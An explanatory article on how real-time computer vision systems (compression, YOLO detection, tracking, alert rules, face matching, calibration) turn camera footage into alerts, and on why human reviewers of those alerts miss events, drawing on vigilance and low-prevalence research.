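# Real-time computer vision in high-risk settings and the limits of human review

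## What does a real-time vision system do between the camera and the alert?

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as where people are in a picture, what a number plate reads, or whether a driver's eyes are shut. A real-time vision system does this as images arrive from a camera, fast enough for a person or machine to act on the result immediately. Driverless cars use such systems to steer. Police forces use them to search crowds for wanted people, railways to find intruders on the tracks, road authorities to catch drivers holding phones, and employers to check who is wearing a helmet.

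Older camera networks mostly recorded footage. Staff watched some of the screens and checked the recordings after an incident. With automatic analysis, software scans the streams first and selects moments for a human reviewer, who confirms, rejects or acts on its output. The reviewer therefore comes in after many processing steps, nearly all of which discard part of what the camera recorded.

### Capture and compression

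A camera delivers still images, or frames, commonly 10 to 30 a second. Uncompressed video at 1,280 by 720 pixels, 30 frames a second and three bytes per pixel comes to about 7 terabytes a day. The stored video is far smaller because it is compressed, usually under the H.264 or H.265 standard. *BLUE* (Baid, James and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an Indian video company, gives a figure of roughly 2 to 5 gigabytes per camera per day. The encoder cuts each frame into blocks, looks for a similar block in an earlier frame and stores only what has changed. Where almost nothing has changed, it stores an instruction to repeat the old block. It also drops fine detail, and drops more at stronger compression settings.

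Detection software tolerates video compression up to a point. In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) compressed 50 surveillance videos at five levels and ran the same detector on each version. They measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found (1 is perfect). Cutting the data rate from 2.32 to 0.34 megabits a second left F1 at 0.89, but the heaviest compression lowered it to 0.76. Detection worsened most for small objects, fast vehicles and dark scenes. Detectors have improved since 2022, but they still cannot recover detail that the encoder has removed.

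Baid and colleagues propose a method that replaces everything that looks like static background with stored pixels from an earlier frame before compressing the video. If the motion filter mistakes a slow or distant person for background, the recording shows an earlier image of that spot.

Some systems also skip whole frames. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs five kinds of analysis on one laptop graphics processor. With all five under full load, it processed about 10 of every 30 frames and deliberately skipped 63% to keep up with the live video. Skipping frames hardly matters for detecting a suitcase, but the system can miss a quick hand movement that happens between the frames it processes.

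### Boxes, classes and scores

Each remaining frame goes into a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers using images in which people have marked the objects. A common choice for live video is the YOLO ("you only look once") family of networks. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version. The software first scales the frame to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels, so a bag at the far end of a platform may shrink to a few pixels. The network then computes an output for each of 8,400 positions on three grids laid over the image, which measure 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20. Each output contains four numbers that describe a rectangle, called the bounding box, and a score for each class of object on the network's list. On a data-centre graphics chip, this takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds,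 depending on the size of the model, which is less than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second.

A box with its class and score is a detection: it states that a certain kind of object is present at a certain place in the image. The number attached to it is the confidence score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives the formula behind the original YOLO score:

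confidence = P(class | object) × P(object) × IoU

The first factor is the estimated probability that the object is, say, a suitcase, given that there is an object. The second is the probability that there is an object. IoU, or "intersection over union", measures how well the predicted box matches the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The true box is unknown when the system is running, so the network outputs an estimate that it learned to make in training.

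A single score can therefore combine different kinds of doubt. A score of 0.65 may come from 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, where the object is probably a suitcase but the box fits loosely, or from a perfectly placed box around an object that has a 0.65 probability of being a suitcase. Newer versions compute the score differently, but their scores still need not equal the probability that the detection is right, and wrong outputs can have high scores.

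The class list also acts as a filter. If an object's class is not on the list, the system either draws no box around it or labels it as a class that is. Object size matters even during training. Jocher and colleagues point out that in earlier YOLO training, an object smaller than the finest grid step could have no grid point inside its box, in which case the network learned nothing from it. Their version enlarges such boxes when it selects training positions.

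One suitcase covers several grid positions and so tends to produce several boxes. The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, in which the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. *YOLO26* (2025), an earlier account of the same detector, notes that someone has to tune the overlap limit by hand. If the limit is low, a second suitcase half hidden behind the first can be deleted as a duplicate. The YOLO26 detector avoids this step by default because its output stage is trained to give one box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image.

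The system then applies a threshold and reports only detections that score above it. A threshold of 0.5 is common, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025). At that setting, a simple system discards a box that scores 0.49, so the people who review its output never see it.

### From boxes to tracks

The detector processes each frame separately. A second program, the tracker, links boxes across frames to establish that a suitcase in one frame is the same suitcase as in the last. In *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), a paper on drone video, each track stores the centre, width and height of a box and how fast each is changing. The tracker uses these values to predict where the box should be in the next frame, then pairs its predictions with new detections. *Tracking-by-detection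 in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) describes the overlap between predicted and detected boxes as a standard measure for this pairing.

A new track is provisional at first. The drone system confirms it only after several matches in a row and deletes it if one fails, which removes many false detections that last a single frame. A confirmed track is kept for a set number of missed frames, so a pedestrian who walks in front of the suitcase does not erase its track.

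Low-scoring boxes are hard to handle because they often belong to real objects that are partly hidden. *ByteTrack* (2021) introduced a way to use them. Its tracker matches high-scoring boxes to tracks first, then tries the low-scoring boxes on the tracks still unmatched, and drops any low-scoring boxes that remain. The method became widely used, but *ByteTraX* (2026) reports that ByteTrack's tracks still break when scores fluctuate. The object then gets a new ID number, and any rule that counts how long it has been present restarts from zero.

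### From track to alert

Someone has to define, for each camera, when a tracked object such as a suitcase counts as an event. The fullest public description of this work is Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), a report on the French state's trial of automatic video analysis around the 2024 Olympic Games. Installers drew a zone on each camera's picture and set limits for it, for example more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. For luggage, the report gives the example of a bag with nobody beside it for a minute. When a track meets the rule, the system raises an alert, which is a detection that it shows to a person.

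Systems also filter detections before raising an alert. Dumitru and Spînu's system raises an alarm only when a weapon scores above 0.7 and persists over several frames. It also holds back repeat alarms for the same camera, event type and subject during a cooling-off period. The Paris transport operator RATP used a minimum gap of 30 seconds between alerts of the same type from the same zone of a camera, so a second, separate event within that gap raised no alert of its own.

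Reviewers may receive very little information with an alert. At the French railway SNCF, the message gave the camera, date, time and type of event. The system immediately deleted the analysed video, with its outlines and zones, and nothing in the picture marked the object that had triggered the alert. Operators opened their normal video system, checked neighbouring cameras if necessary, and worked out for themselves what the software had reacted to. RATP would have liked a marker on the screen, but SNCF did not want one because it preferred its staff to judge the image without the software's influence. Dumitru and Spînu's system, by contrast, draws every bounding box on the live picture.

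### A suitcase on the platform

Suppose a traveller puts a suitcase down on an open platform, walks out of the camera's view and comes back 100 seconds later. The alert rule requires 60 seconds without a person near the suitcase. The tracker uses only boxes that score above the threshold, and it drops a track after two seconds without one. The scores below are invented.

| Time | Scene | Suitcase score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.60 |
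|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Traveller leaves the case | 0.72 | Clock starts | Clock starts |
| 0:20 | A cloud darkens the platform | 0.55 | Clock at 20 s | Track ends after two seconds |
| 0:30 | The sun returns | 0.70 | Clock at 30 s | New track, clock restarts |
| 1:00 | No change | 0.71 | **Alert** | Clock at 30 s |
| 1:20 | Another cloud | 0.54 | Alert already sent | Track ends again |
| 1:40 | Traveller returns | 0.56 | Alert already sent | **No alert** |

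The case stood on the platform for the same 100 seconds in both columns. With the higher threshold, two clouds were enough to prevent an alert, and without one the reviewer has no way of telling that the platform wasn't empty. A tracker like ByteTrack might have used the boxes with a confidence of 0.55 to continue the old track, and the right-hand column would then also have ended in an alert.

Other details of the scene can change the result. If a stranger sits down beside the case after 50 seconds, the timer stops, because software that does not identify people cannot tell a stranger from the owner. The Comité d'évaluation lists this among the causes of failure. The system also sends a false alert if the owner is standing one step outside the camera's view.

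### False alerts, misses and precision

Each outcome falls into one of four cells:

| | A suitcase is abandoned | No suitcase is abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| **The system raises an alert** | Correct alert | False alert |
| **The system stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alert (a false positive) is an alert for something that is not there or, with faces, for the wrong person. A miss (a false negative) is a real event or person that the system did not report. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct:

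precision = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts)

Precision does not count misses, so a system whose only alert in a year is correct has a precision of 100%, even if it misses every other event.

Whether an alert counts as a false positive is not always clear-cut. When the software flags an object as abandoned but its owner is just out of view, the Comité d'évaluation is willing to count the detection as correct, because the software applied its rule correctly and a person could then check. The committee separates technical false positives, where the software misread the image, from operational ones, where it read the image correctly but the event was of no interest, such as an authorised worker on the tracks. Two operators who count these differently will publish different precision figures for the same software.

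Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, because real and harmless objects overlap in their scores. Take an invented day with 20 abandoned cases and 200 harmless things that resemble them, such as benches, buckets and shadows. At a threshold of 0.50, perhaps 18 of the cases and 40 of the harmless things score high enough. The reviewer gets 58 alerts, precision is 31%, and the system misses 2 cases. At 0.70, perhaps 11 cases and 6 harmless things remain. The reviewer now gets 17 alerts at a precision of 65%, and the system misses 9 cases. (If real cases are rarer, precision falls at either setting, though the software is no worse.)

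Dumitru and Spînu measured a trade-off of this kind in fire and smoke detection. They ran a detector on 4,306 still images, with and without extra filters for score, size and colour. The filters cut the false-alarm rate on harmless images from 19.4% to 8.9%, but also cut detection of real fire and smoke from 89.7% to 53.6%. With the filters, about 210 fewer harmless images triggered alerts, but the system missed fire or smoke in about 830 more images.

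Using several video frames can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. When the same system waited until a detection had lasted several frames, false alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1. It still caught 23 of the 24 clips with fire or smoke, while the raw detector had caught all 24. The samples are small, and waiting delays the alarm. In a demonstration clip, the fire alarm came after 1.9 seconds and the weapon alarm after 3.2. That delay hardly matters for a suitcase, but a car at motorway speed travels about 60 metres in two seconds.

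### How face matching differs

Live facial recognition compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist, the set of face images that the system searches for. A detector first draws a box around each face. A second network then converts the face into a vector, a fixed list of numbers (512 of them in the system of Dumitru and Spînu). This network is trained to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar vectors for photographs of different people. To add someone to the watchlist, an operator only has to store another vector, whereas a detector would have to be retrained for each new person because it can only name the classes it learned in training.

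The system then computes a similarity score between the passing face's vector and each vector on the list. A common measure is cosine similarity. The software scales every vector to length 1, multiplies the two vectors number by number, and adds up the products. The result is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for unrelated ones. Some systems instead use the straight-line distance *d* between the scaled vectors, which is equivalent because similarity = 1 − *d*²/2.

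Every passer-by has a closest entry on the watchlist, even if they are not on it, so the system uses a threshold to decide whether that entry counts as a match. If a commuter's best score is 0.58, a threshold of 0.55 produces an alert with a name attached, while a threshold of 0.64 produces no alert. Dumitru and Spînu use what they call a double threshold, accepting a match only if the distance is below 1.0 and the similarity is above 0.4. By the formula above, a distance of 1.0 corresponds to a similarity of 0.5, so the second condition never rejects a face that has passed the first.

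They tested the rule on a public collection of photographs, with 96 enrolled people and 4,069 strangers. It identified 97.0% of the pictures of enrolled people and accepted none of the strangers. With a stricter distance limit of 0.8, it identified 83.0%. The test left out pictures in which the software did not find exactly one face. The watchlist was also short, and a longer one gives each passer-by more chances to resemble somebody on it.

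None of the 512 numbers stands for a facial feature such as a nose or a scar, so a reviewer cannot tell from them why two vectors are close and has to compare the faces themselves.

### Vision-language models

Developers are now adding vision-language models to these systems. These models take images and text as input and reply in text. Because they are trained on large collections of images and text, they don't need a fixed list of classes, so an operator can ask in plain language whether anyone has left a bag behind.

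Vision-language models need much more computing per frame than a detector, so they tend to run after one. In *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026), a detector and tracker follow each shopper, and a lightweight filter looks for people who have lingered for at least three seconds and show signals such as a hand moving towards the body. The system sends the vision-language model five frames from the last five seconds only when the filter flags someone. At 30 frames a second, that is 5 frames out of 150, and the model never analyses shoppers the filter doesn't flag.

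The quality of the descriptions depends on the model and its input. In a second paper on the compression method, also titled *BLUE* (Baid, James and colleagues, 2026), a mid-sized open model described single frames from surveillance video, and a larger model graded the descriptions against the datasets' own labels. On one dataset, the average score was 4.59 out of 10 with or without the extra compression; on the other, it was 4.31 without it and 4.26 with it. Running scored lowest, at about 1.3, which is unsurprising because the model saw only one still image. Stronger models given several frames should do better, so these scores reflect the smaller model and single-frame input more than the technique.

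### Where the reviewer stands

Human review can mean three quite different jobs: approving each output before anything happens, supervising while the system acts by itself, or checking afterwards.

| | Policing | Transport | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving before action** | An officer compares a face match with the person before stopping them | A clerk confirms a phone in a driver's hand before the fine goes out | A guard looks at an intruder alert before sending a patrol |
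| **Supervising during action** | A pilot watches a drone follow a suspect automatically | A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car | A worker stands by the stop button of a camera-guided robot |
| **Checking afterwards** | An auditor samples last month's face alerts | An official hears an appeal against a camera fine | A manager re-examines a delivery driver's disputed safety score |

The French operators used software that could only signal, and a person decided whether to send anyone. Someone in that position can stop a false alert but never receives an alert for an event the software misses. A supervisor can see the scene and could in principle notice what the software has missed, if there is time to notice and act. Checking afterwards allows more time, but by then the fine or arrest has already happened and the evidence may be gone. RATP, for example, kept the video from its trial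 for 24 hours.

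## How much of the output can a person look at?

A control room with 300 cameras running at 25 frames a second receives 7,500 frames every second, too many for people to review one by one. People follow moving pictures rather than single frames, so counting streams is fairer. If one person could follow nine streams, which is a generous estimate, watching all 300 would take 34 people at all times. Reviewers therefore look at alerts and see little of the other footage.

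The software has to be very selective for that to work. Even one mistaken alert per 225,000 frames adds up to 120 mistaken alerts an hour across 300 cameras.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose alerts arrive at random and one reviewer needs 25 seconds on average to check each of them. That reviewer can handle at most 144 an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the share of time the reviewer is busy and the average time an alert waits before anyone opens it:

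busy share ρ = alerts per second × seconds per check

average wait = seconds per check × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

At 120 alerts an hour and 25 seconds per alert, ρ is 120 × 25 ÷ 3,600, or 0.83, and the wait is 25 × 0.83 ÷ 0.17, about 125 seconds. The wait grows without limit as 1 − ρ, the fraction of the reviewer's time that is spare, approaches zero.

| Alerts per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
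| 60 | 42% | 18 seconds |
| 100 | 69% | 57 seconds |
| 120 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 130 | 90% | 4 minutes |
| 140 | 97% | 15 minutes |
| 150 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With 300 cameras, 120 alerts an hour is an average of one per camera every two and a half hours, and 140 is one every two hours and nine minutes. Few people would notice that difference on any one camera, but the average wait for review is seven times as long at 140 alerts an hour.

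The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the reviewer takes them in order without a break, and that many checks are short and a few are long. If every check took exactly 25 seconds, the waits would be half as long. Real alerts tend to come in bunches, since one rain shower can trigger many cameras at once, and this makes the waits longer. The figures are also long-run averages. At 140 alerts an hour, a queue that starts empty would take far more than one shift to reach a typical wait of 15 minutes.

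A reviewer who falls behind can catch up by looking less carefully. At 140 alerts an hour, cutting the average check from 25 seconds to 20 reduces the wait from 15 minutes to 70 seconds. Adding a second reviewer instead would reduce it to about 8 seconds, but each reviewer would have nothing to check for half of the shift.

### Watching several screens

Before automatic analysis, operators had to find events by watching. Tickner and Poulton asked people to look for suspicious events on simultaneous camera feeds from a prison. *Looking for trouble*, a later study of eye movements during live CCTV work, reports that these viewers detected 83% of events with 4 monitors, 84% with 9 and 64% with 16. When Wallace and Diffley interviewed working operators, half said they were comfortable with up to 4 screens, and 82% were confident with no more than 16.

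Actual workloads are often heavier. *Searching in CCTV*, an experiment on arranging camera pictures on a display, puts 27 scenes at the lower end of what one operator has to monitor. Each scene in the experiment was about 3 degrees wide, roughly the width of a three-centimetre picture seen from 60 centimetres away.

People also miss things on a single screen. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, showed film of an alley to 84 soldiers whose duties included monitoring cameras and 87 civilians who had never done so, and asked them to describe anything suspicious aloud. During a staged quarrel with a drug deal and a bicycle theft, a woman walked across the back of the scene, put a parcel on the ground, looked into the camera and left. In another version she carried no parcel and wore a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder. She was visible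 for nine seconds. Of the viewers, 55% missed the woman with the parcel and 79% missed the pirate, and the soldiers' experience did not make them less likely to miss her.

In a pilot test, the researchers told 20 viewers to look for the woman, and all of them saw her. The picture was therefore clear enough to see her, and viewers who missed her did so because they were following the quarrel. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. An alert could plausibly have the same effect by fixing the reviewer's attention on one event while another happens nearby.

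### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. People watched it for about two hours and reported the double steps. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay highly attentive for that long.

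People detect fewer signals the longer they watch, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews more than 75 years of research on it. In Mackworth's experiments, the decline was clear after the first half hour. Giving participants a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed it, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

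Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such tasks, separates two reasons for missing a target. The person may have lower sensitivity, which means they are worse at telling targets from everything else, or a stricter criterion, which means they want more evidence before reporting a target. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as hits.

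Studies from the 1960s and 1970s mostly found that people became stricter. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, with a fairly large average effect of 0.71. Later critics pointed out that many of these experiments produced very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. A person who looks away or daydreams also reports nothing during that time, which looks in the data like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the cause of the vigilance decrement among the field's central questions.

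The practical remedies depend partly on the answer. Better pictures won't help a reviewer who has stopped looking at them.

In some inspection work, performance declines little or not at all over time. European Union rules allow airport staff to inspect X-ray images of cabin baggage for only 20 minutes at a time, a limit probably based on vigilance research. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) tested this limit with 71 professional screeners, who inspected images for an hour either without a break or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline in either group, although the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

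Buser then ran a four-month field study at an international airport, where one group could screen for up to 60 minutes. The system inserted pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags and recorded whether the screeners found them. Their hit rate fell with time only when they handled many images per minute. In an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, the hit rate also fell with time, by 2 percentage points, only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

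Baggage screeners have to decide about every image, whereas Mackworth's volunteers could let the pointer go round without doing anything. A reviewer working through a steady flow of alerts is probably more like a screener. Someone who waits for an occasional alert, or watches a system that nearly always works, is more like Mackworth's volunteers.

### Rare targets

Even observers who aren't tired miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images of simulated luggage and varied the share of images that contained a target. Wolfe's team reported, and Näsholm and colleagues recount, that volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

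Professional screeners also miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. Buser's screeners found a smaller share when one bag in eight contained a weapon than when one in two did. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they had become more reluctant to report anything. Wolfe and colleagues later gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags in which banned objects were common only in the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners did better on that set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

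The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Radiologists later read the same cases in a session where cancer was common. The news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the later session. Both figures come from the same X-rays, so the gap can't be explained by some images being harder to read.

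An experiment on video surveillance had a similar result. *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes how 108 people watched four camera views for two hours. They had to count and classify hats, and click a mouse to call the police if they saw a threat. Viewers whose footage contained two threats missed about 45% of them, while those whose footage contained 25 missed 25%. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as a person brandishing a knife. Counting hats took up much of the viewers' attention, so an operator who only looks for threats may miss fewer.

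How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who gets many genuine alerts for people on the tracks may still be badly prepared to spot a weapon that appears once a year.

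Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (an effect size of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not clearly change. Professional experience made no reliable difference. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because they lacked the necessary data.

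The main new finding is that the effect was stronger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people learn after nearly every image that nothing was there, and they come to expect nothing. Some classification experiments without feedback have found the opposite, with people starting to put borderline cases into a category as it became rare. The effect on a reviewer may therefore depend on whether anyone reports back. If patrols keep reporting that the platform was empty, the reviewer will probably become less willing to report a target.

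Researchers have had trouble reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Adding extra targets worked better. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Mixing in 50 more displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of the ordinary Ts that the students found. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Inserting pictures of guns into a reviewer's work may therefore do little to help the reviewer detect knives.

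### What a better detector leaves to the reviewer

For someone who reviews alerts, prevalence is the detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. Software can make the reviewer's job easier by raising precision. Suppose a network of 300 cameras records ten real events a day. An old detector catches eight of them and raises 492 false alerts, so 1.6% of its alerts are genuine. A new one catches nine and raises 21 false alerts, so its precision is 30%. If reviewers dismissed 30% of genuine alerts under the old system, as Wolfe's volunteers did at a prevalence of 1%, five or six of the ten events would get a response. Under the new system, seven or eight would get one even if reviewers dismissed 16% of genuine alerts, the volunteers' rate at a prevalence of 10%. Luggage experiments are only a rough guide to how people review camera alerts, but the new detector is clearly better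 in this example.

But the new system sends an alert every 48 minutes, while the old one sent one about every three minutes. The reviewer now spends most of the shift waiting, in conditions much like those in which Mackworth found that attention fades. Anyone who watches the unflagged video for events the software missed now has one to find in 7,200 hours of recording, down from two.

Suppose the operator then lets the software handle the obvious cases and send only the doubtful ones to the reviewer. If eight of the nine genuine alerts are obvious, the reviewer is left with 22 alerts, of which one is genuine. Prevalence has dropped from 30% to under 5%, although the detector is as good as before.

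When precision is very high, the false alerts become the rare targets. If 98 out of 100 alerts are correct, a reviewer who has confirmed dozens in a row may also confirm the two false ones. Papesh and colleagues found a similar effect when people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces and few of the pairs showed different people. Caruso and colleagues report that the prevalence effect appeared in those comparisons only when participants got feedback. The habit of confirming also strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

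The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and other automated systems. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, often because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They leave the operator to do the tasks they could not automate and to watch the automatic system in case it fails. Vigilance research had already shown that people watch badly when little happens. An alarm can alert them to a failure, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working properly.

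Bainbridge also argued that taking over from a machine requires practice and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and people get both by doing the work that the machine now does. When a machine that rarely fails does fail, the person who takes over is out of practice and, in a car, may have only seconds to act. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most investment in training.

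Her argument applies best to supervisors and to people who are supposed to catch what the system misses. It is weaker for reviewers of alerts, who practise every time they check one. But a reviewer who sees only flagged scenes has little chance to learn what an ordinary evening on that platform looks like.

### When filtering frees attention

The usual reply is that people were never good at watching walls of screens, and that software which removes the uneventful hours lets them concentrate on the rest. Dumitru and Spînu argue for automatic video analysis in general on the grounds that one operator may face dozens of streams and that attention drops after a fairly short time. The evidence supports much of this. Tickner and Poulton's viewers did much better with 9 monitors than with 16, and Buser's screeners kept up their performance for an hour when they had to make a decision about each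 image. Filtering also shortens the queue, since halving the load from 140 alerts an hour to 70 cuts the average wait from 15 minutes to 24 seconds.

The benefit of freeing a reviewer's attention depends first on what the filter removes. If the software reliably detects the events that matter, the reviewer loses nothing by ignoring the other streams, but paying closer attention to the alerts won't help them catch events the software misses.

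The reviewer needs enough spare capacity to handle a busy quarter of an hour without rushing, and enough genuine and false alerts to keep expecting both. No alert threshold will provide that mix on a railway that gets one real intruder alert a week. The operator can insert test events, if they resemble real ones closely enough, or give the reviewer other work between alerts. With the second option, the reviewer no longer watches the screen for events the software misses, so it makes sense only if the operator has another way to find them.

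## Why do vision systems make errors that look like ordinary outputs?

Wrong detections look like correct ones because the network computes boxes and scores in the same way whatever the pixels show. If it scores a bin bag 0.82 as a suitcase, the reviewer sees a box labelled "suitcase" with a score of 0.82. Reviewers could work much faster if wrong detections looked different. When the network misses a suitcase on an otherwise empty platform, it outputs nothing, just as it would if the platform were empty.

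### How a model can be 95% "sure" of something it has never seen

An object outside the detector's class list can get a known label with a score above the threshold, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes. This comes partly from the way many networks turn raw scores into percentages. The usual formula is called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)]

Here sᵢ is the raw score for class i, K is the number of classes, and exp(s) is 2.718 raised to the power s. The results are all positive and add up to 1.

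Suppose a model can label objects only as suitcases, dogs or people, and someone leaves a folded wheelchair in front of the camera. The raw scores below are invented.

| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase | 5.0 | 148.4 | 95.4% |
| Dog | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.9% |
| Person | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7% |

The percentages have to add up to 100, and there is no row for "none of these". The 95% means only that the wheelchair scored much higher as a suitcase than as a dog or a person, not that it looks much like a suitcase. If all three raw scores were 4 points lower, the percentages would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

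Many detectors score each class separately instead, so all the scores can be low at once. This helps only if unfamiliar objects get low scores. In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 20 classes and tested it on images containing 15,704 objects from other classes. The version without an "unknown" label put a box on 67.3% of these objects and gave each boxed object a known label. It labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases. The 67.3% figure includes low-scoring boxes, some of which a threshold would remove in normal use.

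### What a score of 0.95 ought to mean

A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right: of all the detections that score 0.8, 80% should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | score = p) = p for every p. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the detections into groups by score, compare the average score in each group with the share that is correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

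ECE = Σ (detections in group ÷ all detections) × |share correct − average score|

Here is an invented example with 100 detections:

| Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A reviewer who takes the top scores literally expects two or three errors among the first 50 detections, but there are eight.

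Scores can have a low ECE and still not help a reviewer find errors. In this example, 75 of the 100 detections are correct, so a system that gave every detection a score of 0.75 would have an ECE of zero, but the reviewer couldn't use the scores to decide which to check first. ECE also leaves out missed objects, because they have no score.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made overconfidence a well-known problem and proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling. Developers divide all the raw scores by a number T before applying softmax, and choose T using images whose correct labels they know. With T = 2, the 95% score for labeling the wheelchair a suitcase falls to 76%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the order of the classes never changes. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and the system still labels the wheelchair a suitcase.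 Developers also use the same T for every image, which can make correct predictions underconfident while leaving wrong ones with scores that are too high, according to *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022).

The correction also depends on the images developers used to choose T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were slightly overconfident on familiar data and became more overconfident as the data differed more from their training data. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can worsen even when accuracy is partly maintained, and that larger models with more training data tend to do better on both. Recent models may therefore be better calibrated than those of 2017, but an operator who checked the scores in summer still can't assume they mean the same in fog.

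### Night, clothing and blurred images

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained or set up on and those it processes in use. Some shifts, such as snow or darkness, are obvious to people, but others are hard to anticipate because they make things easier for a human to see.

The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested how three 2023 cars braked for an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction from a speed of 25 miles per hour. These are the results with low-beam headlights:

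| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V, unlit road | Honda CR-V, lit road | Mazda CX-5, unlit road | Mazda CX-5, lit road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips on limbs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lit road had the federally recommended 20 lux. Reflective strips help drivers recognise a walking person from the way the limbs move, but two of the cars did not slow at all for the dummy wearing them. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every run but one, so not all automatic braking systems fail this way. The institute doesn't know why the other two cars failed. Some braking systems combine a camera with radar, and the test measured the whole system, not just its vision software.

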